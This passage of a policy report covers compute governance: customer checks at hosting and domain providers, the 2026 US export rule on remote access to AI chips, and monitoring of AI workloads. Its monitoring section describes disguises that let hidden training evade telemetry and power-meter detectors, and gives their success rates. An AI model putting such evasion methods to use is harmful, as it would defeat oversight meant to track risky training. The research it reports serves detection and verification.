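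A customer refused by one provider might be accepted by another, unless the providers share their suspicions. US banks are allowed to do this, and more than 65,000 of the suspicious activity reports that they and other institutions filed in 2025 mentioned information shared in this way. Sharing helps to catch criminals who move from bank to bank, but it can also spread a mistake about an honest customer. It would help if customers had a right to learn why they were refused and to correct the record, though a provider would sometimes have to withhold details that might tip off a criminal.

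### India's rules for hosting companies

India has tried something closer to KYC for the cloud. On 28 April 2022 its Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, issued directions that require data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) to keep customer records for at least five years after the service ends. A virtual private server is a share of a machine that a customer rents, and a VPN hides a user's internet address by sending traffic through another server.

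According to the Internet Society (2022), the records must contain the customer's validated name, address and contact number, the period and purpose of the hire, the customer's ownership pattern, and the internet addresses the customer received or used. They must also include the email address, internet address and time from the original registration. The US draft required much of the same information, but only about foreign customers and for two years after the account closed.

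Beyond identity, the directions require service providers to keep logs of all their computer systems for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction and hand them over when CERT-In orders it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objected that the directions did not make clear which systems the logging rule covered, and that storing data in India would make government surveillance easier because the country lacked strong legal safeguards.

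Several VPN companies removed their Indian servers before the rules took effect. MediaNama (2022) reported in June that ExpressVPN and then Surfshark were doing so because of the rules. Proton VPN followed, and according to Inc42's *Proton VPN Removes India Servers*, the government refused to change the rules and told providers to comply or leave. But in late June CERT-In postponed the duty to validate names and contact details. Lele described the delay as a response to the withdrawals in *Cert-In extends deadline for VPN cybersecurity norms till Sept 25*.

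ExpressVPN could keep its Indian customers after leaving. NDTV explained that users could still choose an "India (via Singapore)" or "India (via UK)" server, which gave them an Indian internet address from a machine in another country. The rule had made the servers, and any records they held, harder for Indian police to reach.

Not every cloud company would react like this. VPN companies sell privacy, and keeping a five-year record of their users would remove most of what they offer. They can also move their servers easily, whereas a company with billions of dollars' worth of data centres in a country can't. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all continued to operate in India. India's experience is therefore a better guide to what small providers that can move easily and have privacy-conscious customers would do than to what large cloud companies would do.

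No one appears to have published a measurement of whether the directions reduced abuse. A study could compare the number of attacks from Indian internet addresses before and after September 2022 with the trend in similar countries. The virtual servers would complicate this comparison, because an attack that passed through a machine in Singapore could appear to come from India. Researchers would also have to check whether the attackers had moved to hosting companies elsewhere.

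### Domain names

Criminals need domain names to run fake bank websites and control infected computers. Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires accurate records of who registers each domain, including the person's name, email address and telephone number. The rule applies to the registries that run endings such as .de or .fr and to the companies that sell domain names. Both must publish their procedures for verifying the data and answer justified requests for it within 72 hours.

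Member states choose how to put this into national law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline for doing so. The directive's introductory text calls for companies to verify at least one means of contacting the customer, which could be as simple as emailing a link to click. A criminal with a disposable email address can pass such a test, and the directive does not require bank-style checks. No study appears to have isolated the effect of Article 28 on malicious registrations.

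China made a much stricter change in December 2009, when the registry for .cn began to require paper applications with identity documents and business licences. Using registration records and collections of spam, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues found in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011) that spammers largely stopped registering new .cn names and turned to other endings, especially Russia's .ru. The rule would therefore have made much less difference to people receiving spam than it did to .cn.

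More recent research suggests that price and convenience also matter. *INFERMAL* (2024), a project funded by ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, compared the practices of domain name sellers with the number of malicious registrations they attracted. Strict registration requirements were associated with fewer malicious registrations, while low prices and tools for registering names automatically were associated with more. The study could not assign sellers to different policies at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. The findings are consistent with the Chinese experience, in which a burdensome check drove spammers to sellers that were easier to use.

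### How far the evidence applies to AI computing

Identity checks should work better on large purchases of AI computing than they do on bank accounts. FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 businesses, whereas only a few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model. A provider can also afford to investigate each large customer, since a $50,000 investigation would add only 0.1 percent to a $50 million order. The same investigation would cost more than Brackwater's order of sixteen chips for thirty days, which would come to about $34,600 if each chip cost $3 an hour.

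Splitting orders may also be less of a problem than splitting cash deposits. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less computing than their threshold or far more. Someone with $12,000 in cash can easily make two deposits, but a customer who needs ten times the threshold would have to run more than ten accounts, each with a convincing owner.

A developer whom the large providers refuse also has to find thousands of advanced chips elsewhere, perhaps through smugglers or a shell company, which is expensive and may delay it by months. This is the same kind of deterrence as the Dutch smugglers' 15 percent, and a count of refused customers would not include it either. The government would still need people to enforce the rule. Egan and Heim point out that AI has no established equivalent of the bodies that police money laundering, and propose a new unit in the Commerce Department.

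Inference is different because a person can misuse a finished model for very little money. If an attack takes five dollars' worth of computing, a way around the checks that adds 15 percent costs 75 cents. The attacker can also move to a less careful host, as the spammers did when they left .cn, or run an open-weight model at home. Checking every small customer would therefore impose the costs of banking's identity checks on millions of people and would probably deter less misuse than those checks do.

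Fraud victims can also often tell investigators which account received the money, a lead that investigators of AI misuse usually lack. The verified name on that account gives the police somewhere to start. In 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds through FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, and its partners froze about half and returned $95.5 million.

A hacked company may find the hackers' software on its machines, but the software rarely shows which AI model helped write it or which account paid for the model. Even if the host's identity records were accurate, the police would not know to ask for them. Identity records are more useful when the attack comes directly from a rented server, because the victim's logs may contain the server's internet address and the police can ask the provider who was renting it at the time.

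## Export rules on renting AI chips remotely

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American AI chips could often rent them from a data centre in another country. A new US export rule restricts this by making a data centre's supply of chips depend partly on who its customers are. The rule therefore relies on much the same ownership records as a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme.

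### Why the chip controls did not cover renting

The United States has been tightening controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. A supplier needs a licence to send these chips to China, or to a company anywhere else whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A firm in Shenzhen therefore can't avoid the controls by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that lawyers saw new US guidance on such subsidiaries as mainly a clarification, because older rules already restricted their purchases.

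The Malaysian subsidiary could still rent the chips from a Malaysian data centre. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS, which runs US export controls, concluded that export rules did not apply to supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The customer receives the results of a calculation, while the chips stay in the data centre.

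The gap became much more important as AI developers began to need thousands of chips. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Even half that share would be a large exception to a policy meant to limit China's access to computing.

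Renting differs from smuggling, which the older rules already prohibited. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The new rule has separate licence requirements for the two problems.

### Who needs a licence

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a supplier to have a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain customers. The rule therefore restricts the movement of chips rather than simply declaring that renting one out is an export. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

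These customers are headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent that is. Group D:5 covers more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company meets the test, but the Shanghai office of a German carmaker does not.

This test is simpler than the ownership test in the 2024 proposal on identity checks, which counted anyone holding 25 percent of a company. But a start-up founded in Beijing might move its headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its engineers in China. The data centre would then have to judge whether the move was genuine and whether the company still had a Chinese parent.

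The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so customers can't avoid it by renting through a reseller. Suppliers also can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers can't use this exemption if they know the chips are for a restricted use.

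The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand imports chips for local banks and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese AI company, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point. The rule is much more demanding than a single check at the time of sale, because customers and their owners change.

The new licence requirement appears not to cover data centres in the United States. BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located", but a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, and the export rules define a transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A Chinese company might therefore still be able to rent thousands of chips in Virginia. American investigators could at least demand the provider's records there, which would be harder in Malaysia. Wiley similarly concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 opinion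 considerably but does not entirely reverse it.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the reports are monthly. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

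### How many chips make a significant volume

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. US export rules calculate the TPP of a chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The figure for speed is the chip's theoretical maximum. The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Chips process long, precise numbers more slowly, so multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from getting a lower score by quoting only the chip's speed on those numbers.

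Nvidia's H200 performs up to about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
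| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

At $3 per chip-hour, 758 H200 chips would cost about $1.6 million a month, so the rule is aimed at substantial companies. If a Shenzhen firm bought Brackwater, the security company would have a Chinese parent, but its sixteen chips, if they were H200s, would have a combined TPP of only about 253,000, or 2 percent of the threshold.

The threshold is still low compared with what leading developers use to train their models. Chips with a total TPP of 12 million, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that President Biden's 2023 order set as its threshold. A low figure makes more sense for inference, which BIS also wants to restrict, because several hundred chips can run a finished model for many users or run many copies of it as hacking agents.

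TPP measures how much computing a customer can use at one time, not how much it uses in total. A company that rents 700 H200 chips for a year stays under the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first can do about 46 times as much computing. Egan and Heim's proposal for a running total would treat these two customers more sensibly. A capacity limit is easier to apply, though, because the provider knows how many chips it is renting out before the customer starts work.

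A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites. Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Three linked sites with 300 H200 chips each would exceed it. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

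The outcome is less clear when a customer splits its order among unrelated providers. Ten providers could each rent the customer 700 H200 chips without reaching the threshold, if their sites were not linked. As with identity checks, splitting orders would help customers who run finished models more than those who train new ones.

Companies will also need to know whether to add together the computing used by different customers. BIS's introduction refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H200 chips at one site, whether the data centre needs a licence could depend on which wording applies. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment by then on the threshold and how to add up computing.

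### What suppliers and data centres have to find out

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. A data centre would have to find out where each large customer is headquartered, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent, and ask resellers whom they supply. It would also need a current count of the chips available to each customer, and would have to repeat the ownership check after a takeover.

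The chip seller has a harder task because it usually doesn't deal with the people who rent the chips. Its duty depends on what it knows, but US export rules count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. A company also can't protect itself by deliberately ignoring the facts. A seller such as Nvidia therefore has good reason to ask smaller cloud companies for customer lists before shipping chips to them.

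Such lists are commercially sensitive, even though they contain no prompts or code. A chip supplier would learn from them which AI developers were expanding and which cloud companies had won their business. A data centre could limit the disclosure by naming only customers near the threshold, or by having an independent auditor certify that it had no customers in the restricted group. The supplier would have to decide whether to rely on the certificate, since it could face penalties if the certificate was wrong.

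The basic licence test is an account-level obligation. A provider can identify the customer's parent company and count the customer's chips even if it can't decrypt anything on them. The test also affects almost no small customers, so it intrudes on privacy much less than the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreign account.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement for remote access does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that a website shows each visitor. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". Without the exemption, a Chinese shopping site might need a licence to run its recommender system near its customers in Jakarta.

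The difficulty is that the same chips can train a language model. ByteDance, for example, develops chatbots and also owns TikTok, which depends on recommendations. A data centre can verify that its customer belongs to ByteDance and is renting 1,000 H200 chips, but this doesn't show what the customer is using them for.

The customer may also use the chips for both purposes. Suppose it assigns 700 of them to recommendations and 300 to a language model. If the recommendation work doesn't count, the other 300 chips have a TPP of about 4.7 million and the data centre needs no licence. If the customer switches all 1,000 to the language model at night, when fewer people are shopping, the figure rises to 15.8 million but the invoice stays the same.

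BIS explains in its introduction why recommender systems are exempt, but does not specify what evidence would prove that a customer is running one. A written declaration would be the easiest evidence to obtain. It would give the data centre grounds to end the contract if it proved false, but it would not identify dishonest customers, who would sign it too.

Public information about the customer's business would make the declaration more convincing. A company with 50 million shoppers in the region may well need hundreds of chips to recommend products to them, whereas a company with 50,000 probably doesn't. The data centre could also check whether usage rises and falls with the number of visitors. Usage records give clues about what a customer is running, although a determined customer could try to disguise its usage.

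Inspecting the software would give stronger evidence, but it would turn an export check into a content-level obligation. The inspector might see the retailer's code and its records of what people buy. The result could still be uncertain, because some newer recommender systems use the same type of neural network as language models. If the customer used confidential computing, the data centre could not inspect the software without the customer's help.

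BIS could keep most of these checks at the account level by accepting a declaration supported by business information and usage records. It could require a closer technical examination only when the records contradicted the declaration. Customers who wanted to avoid an examination could keep their recommender systems on separate chips, which would also make a change of purpose easier to notice.

### Existing services and penalties

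Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing to restricted customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise, they must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions could be a serious threat to a data centre that needs new American chips every few years to remain competitive.

Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". An owner who imported chips while the 2009 and 2014 opinions were in force could argue that continuing to rent them out involves no new export that would need a licence. BIS might reply that its controls now cover the use of the chips, but the owner would have a stronger case than one who took on a Chinese customer after the rule began.

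The general penalties in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act apply to new violations. The maximum civil fine for a company is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If 758 H200 chips cost $30,000 each, the maximum fine for shipping them without a required licence would be about $45 million. Wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of $1 million.

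BIS also plans to pressure governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them, requiring more licences for chips, or lowering their status in the export control system. It could also place foreign companies that take part in evasion on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Threatening a country gives its authorities a reason to inspect local data centres, which American officials usually can't enter without permission, but it also exposes honest local companies to penalties for their competitors' conduct.

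### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate foreigners' remote access to any item under US export controls, whether through the internet or a cloud service.

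BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, potentially including rentals of chips in Virginia, and would no longer have to base its rules on the movement of a chip. The bill would also make controls on existing data centres easier to defend legally, because the government would not have to show that a new export or transfer had occurred.

After the House vote, the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the trade lawyer Wise (2026) expected that cloud companies would have to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions to comply. The bill's effect would depend largely on the rules BIS wrote afterwards, since a power to regulate remote access could cover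 access to sixteen chips or to 10,000.

### Early responses and objections

Supporters see the November rule as closing an obvious loophole. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. It would be hard to justify refusing to sell a company 5,000 chips while letting it use the same chips over the internet.

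It is less certain whether the government can enforce the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that it runs to 132 pages and that the department issued it without the usual notice and comment. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented in the fellow's experience. The officials who have to interpret the rule for data centres around the world therefore apparently did not draft it.

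Companies may also get less help with compliance than they used to. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes rising fines and a slowdown in government training and outreach. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A large American cloud company can pay lawyers to resolve doubts about linked data centres, but a small operator in Thailand may find it safer to refuse every customer with a Chinese connection, as banks have refused charities working in war zones.

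The rule is easier to enforce because only large installations can exceed the threshold, so BIS has far fewer customers to consider than bank regulators do. Data centres also have a strong incentive to cooperate because they depend on American chips. Neither advantage helps much if a Chinese customer uses a convincing shell company, or if the data centre already has all the chips it needs.

Some companies will also lose business because of the rule. Alibaba warned that it could affect plans to build data centres abroad, according to ABC News. Foreign data centres may lose Chinese tenants, and American chipmakers may lose the sales those tenants would have generated. The case-by-case review and the recommender exemption could reduce the losses, and chipmakers can sell to other customers while demand is strong. The operator of a data centre built mainly for one Chinese company would find it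 much harder to adjust.

Chinese companies could respond by using more domestic chips. In September, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60 percent in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). American restrictions may also speed up the development of competing chips if they guarantee Chinese chipmakers more customers. Companies that move to Chinese clouds would no longer appear in the records of providers that the United States can influence.

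In the short term, however, the substitutes seem inadequate. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that companies in China would have less access to advanced computing and that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Lau could be preparing investors for delays that have other causes, but James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, also thinks Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia chips. So the rule is likely to slow some Chinese developers for now, and its longer-term effect will depend largely on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can supply comparable chips in large numbers.

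## Monitoring accounts and usage without reading content

The November export rule depends on how many chips a customer can use at one time. A compute provider's records also show how long the customer ran the chips and how fully it used them, and often indicate whether it was training a model. Lawmakers could require providers to keep and check this usage data without reading any prompts, files or code.

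### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers help to regulate large-scale AI in four ways. Providers would secure their buildings, networks and machines so that outsiders can't steal a customer's model. They would keep records of who used which chips and for how long. They would verify customers' identities and use the records to check what customers say about their work. They would also enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off access for customers who broke them.

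Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. When a customer orders enough chips for such a run, the provider would ask what they are for. If the customer plans to train a model, the provider would release the chips only after the customer shows that it has notified the government. If the customer says it will only run a finished model, the provider would check the usage records for signs of training, ask about anything inconsistent with that stated use, and refer unexplained cases to the regulator.

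Providers already hold most of the necessary information. Heim and colleagues reviewed privacy policies and interviewed six compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarises their findings.

| Type of record | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank card, internet address | Yes | Often |
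| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machine | Activity of a chip's processing units and memory | Some providers do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | The provider normally can't inspect it |

The main thing missing is a legal duty to use the records. CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that American cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or tell the government about them, and it called the providers' knowledge of their customers "informal awareness". The export rule has since given data centres a reason to check who owns some large customers, but it doesn't require them to report what those customers compute.

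### Counting operations

A provider can estimate a customer's total computing from the bill with the formula used earlier for Brackwater, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and uses 40 percent of their peak speed, the total is:

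10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This is about three times the threshold of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more computing than that poses systemic risk, and the developer has to notify the European Commission. The total is only about a third of the 10^26 operations used as a threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110 and in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Both the European and the Californian duties fall on the developer, so a compute provider's records would serve as a check on what the developer reports.

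The customer would need about 32,000 chips to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at the same utilisation. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 chips at 34 percent utilisation, but by this formula those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

The provider may have to guess the utilisation, but this often matters little. The customer with 10,000 chips would pass the European threshold above 13 percent utilisation and couldn't reach 10^26 operations even at 100 percent. Numerical precision can matter more. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same customer could reach 10^26 at 64 percent utilisation by training with 8-bit numbers.

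Heim and colleagues use the term "theoretical compute budget" for an estimate based on chips and hours. A provider can refine it with an empirical estimate based on machine measurements, such as how busy each chip's processing units were. Both estimates give an upper limit for any single job. The customer in the example might have trained one model with 3.1 × 10^25 operations, trained four smaller ones that each stayed under the European threshold, or spent three months answering users' requests. The provider needs other evidence to determine which of these happened.

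### Telling training from inference

During inference, data pass through the model in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The parameters are then updated. When thousands of chips train one model, they must also exchange results at regular intervals. To identify training, a provider can therefore look for a very large group of chips that stays busy at a fairly constant rate, exchanges data internally in a regular pattern and sends little to the internet.

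Classifiers can learn such patterns from labelled examples. Heim and colleagues cite one that reached 95 percent accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, but they warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake triggers a report to a regulator. The people who ran those jobs also had no reason to hide what they were doing.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected when a customer tries to hide it. They took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. It wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the samples that contained no training, so a provider that judged 10,000 jobs without training on one sample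 each would flag about 306 of them.

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. The disguises included slowing the chips down, inserting idle time, and mixing small amounts of training into a stream of inference. The classifier caught every case when it had seen examples of the disguise. When the researchers withheld one type of disguise from its examples, it still caught an average of 95.2 percent, but only 43 to 87 percent when the evader had studied the inner workings of the previous classifier. A real customer wouldn't give the provider examples of a new disguise in advance, so the lower figures are a better guide to what a skilled evader could do.

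The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training that used several chips, which is encouraging because training large models takes many chips. But the experiments used at most eight chips at a time and assumed that the customer controls only its own software. A customer who rents a whole machine and installs the operating system may be able to falsify some of the counters.

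An AI company that owns its data centre can do this more easily, since no independent provider is watching. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower schemes for these cases. Other researchers have tried measuring power use from outside the chip, so an inspector doesn't have to trust the company's software.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's parameters.

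They made another 680 recordings of training in four disguises. For three of the disguises, a detector built without examples of that disguise still caught at least 99 percent of cases. The fourth, which was the hardest to catch, mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. The researchers then added a rule to detect the dip in power, which raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

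An inspector could learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything else, without having to anticipate how prohibited work might be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on a single H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

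The method also depends on setting the alarm level from recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed one type of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

Putting one meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be cheaper. During large-scale training, power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. This variation concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute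 observations, but metering over a full day still caught at least 87 percent of the runs.

In small-scale tests, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. At $3 per chip-hour, the run in the earlier example would cost about $65 million, so hiding it could add $60 million or more if large models need a similar increase in computing. However, the meter responds to the regular cycle, so other kinds of computing with a similar cycle would also set it off. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on measurements from a real data centre.

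Power readings are much less useful for calculating how much computing took place. The relationship is roughly:

Power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An operator can change the energy used per operation, for example by using shorter numbers, so very different amounts of computing can produce the same power reading. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because an operator who declares 16-bit work can run hidden work in 8-bit numbers, which is twice as fast. With the strictest extra checks, including rerunning the declared work, that figure fell to 5.9 percent. A cloud provider is in a better position than the inspector because it knows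 how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

### Dividing work among providers

A customer can stay below a legal threshold by training a model partly with one provider, then moving the unfinished model to another, or by using several providers at once. To find such customers, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that each provider flag jobs that exceed a limit on total operations, operations per second, or the speed of the connections between machines. The limit on total operations would be far below the legal one, perhaps 10^24 if the law uses 10^26, so that providers would still flag the small pieces of a large run.

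The providers, or a central body, would then add up each customer's flagged jobs, combining jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit low enough that a customer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a leading model, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation.

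Disguising the jobs would not lower these totals. A customer can add fake traffic or meaningless calculations to make training look like a weather simulation, but it still has to perform the operations that training requires.

Seferis and Fist base their case for the scheme on assumptions about providers and have not tested it on real records. The scheme needs reliable identity checks and providers that share their reports. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise considers split training runs hard to detect without such sharing, and finds that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

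Better training methods could also weaken the scheme. Researchers have trained small models at separate sites with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist think training a leading model this way would still produce noticeable traffic, but they concede that their method would fail if the sites needed to exchange almost no data. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size at which a group of chips needs monitoring, which would make tracking more intrusive. It also considers having internet companies look for suspicious transfers, though a competent developer might be able to conceal them. Either measure would extend monitoring to many customers who have never trained a large model.

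### What usage data reveal

Usage data can expose trade secrets even when the provider never opens a file. If a rival learned that an AI company had run 10,000 chips continuously from March to 1 June, it could estimate the size of the company's next model and guess its release date. The rival may even be part of the same company as the provider.

More detailed measurements can reveal more about a model and its users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from physical signals. Other attacks reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model handled each piece of it. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or parameters. That description seems reasonable for readings taken once a second, but it wouldn't justify collecting every available signal at the highest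 possible speed.

Network records are especially sensitive because they can reveal information about encrypted conversations. AI assistants usually send their answers in small pieces, and encryption hides the words but not necessarily the length of each piece. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent. Another attack, Whisper Leak, used the size and timing of encrypted data to infer the topics of prompts to 28 models.

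Requiring providers to keep such records would count as an account-level obligation, but the records could reveal which of its clients' security flaws Brackwater was discussing with its model. Lawmakers should therefore limit how much detail providers record about traffic and prohibit them from using traffic data to infer what customers are writing about.

Monitoring can still be useful within these limits. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, and the simulated data-centre meter needed only two readings a second. A provider could classify the job, keep the result and delete the detailed readings after a short period for appeals. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators receive general usage figures on request, while the details stay confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them.

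### Proving compliance without disclosing data

Some rules may depend on facts that usage data can't show, such as whether a customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues propose that customers prove such facts through confidential computing. A chip would run an agreed checking program inside its protected area and sign the result. The provider or regulator would receive only that result. As of 2024, developers had not fully tested this use of confidential computing in commercial services.

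A developer could also prove that it had not done a large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a system in which the developer produces a verified receipt for every job and shows that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its chips. In 90 days, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. If receipts for small jobs and idle time accounted for 7 × 10^25, the remaining 8 × 10^24 would be too few operations for a run above the European threshold.

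This would require chips with trustworthy meters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring clock cycles or other signs of activity and having the hardware authenticate the reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the broader design behind the receipt system is still at an early stage, so lawmakers can't yet require data centres to use it.

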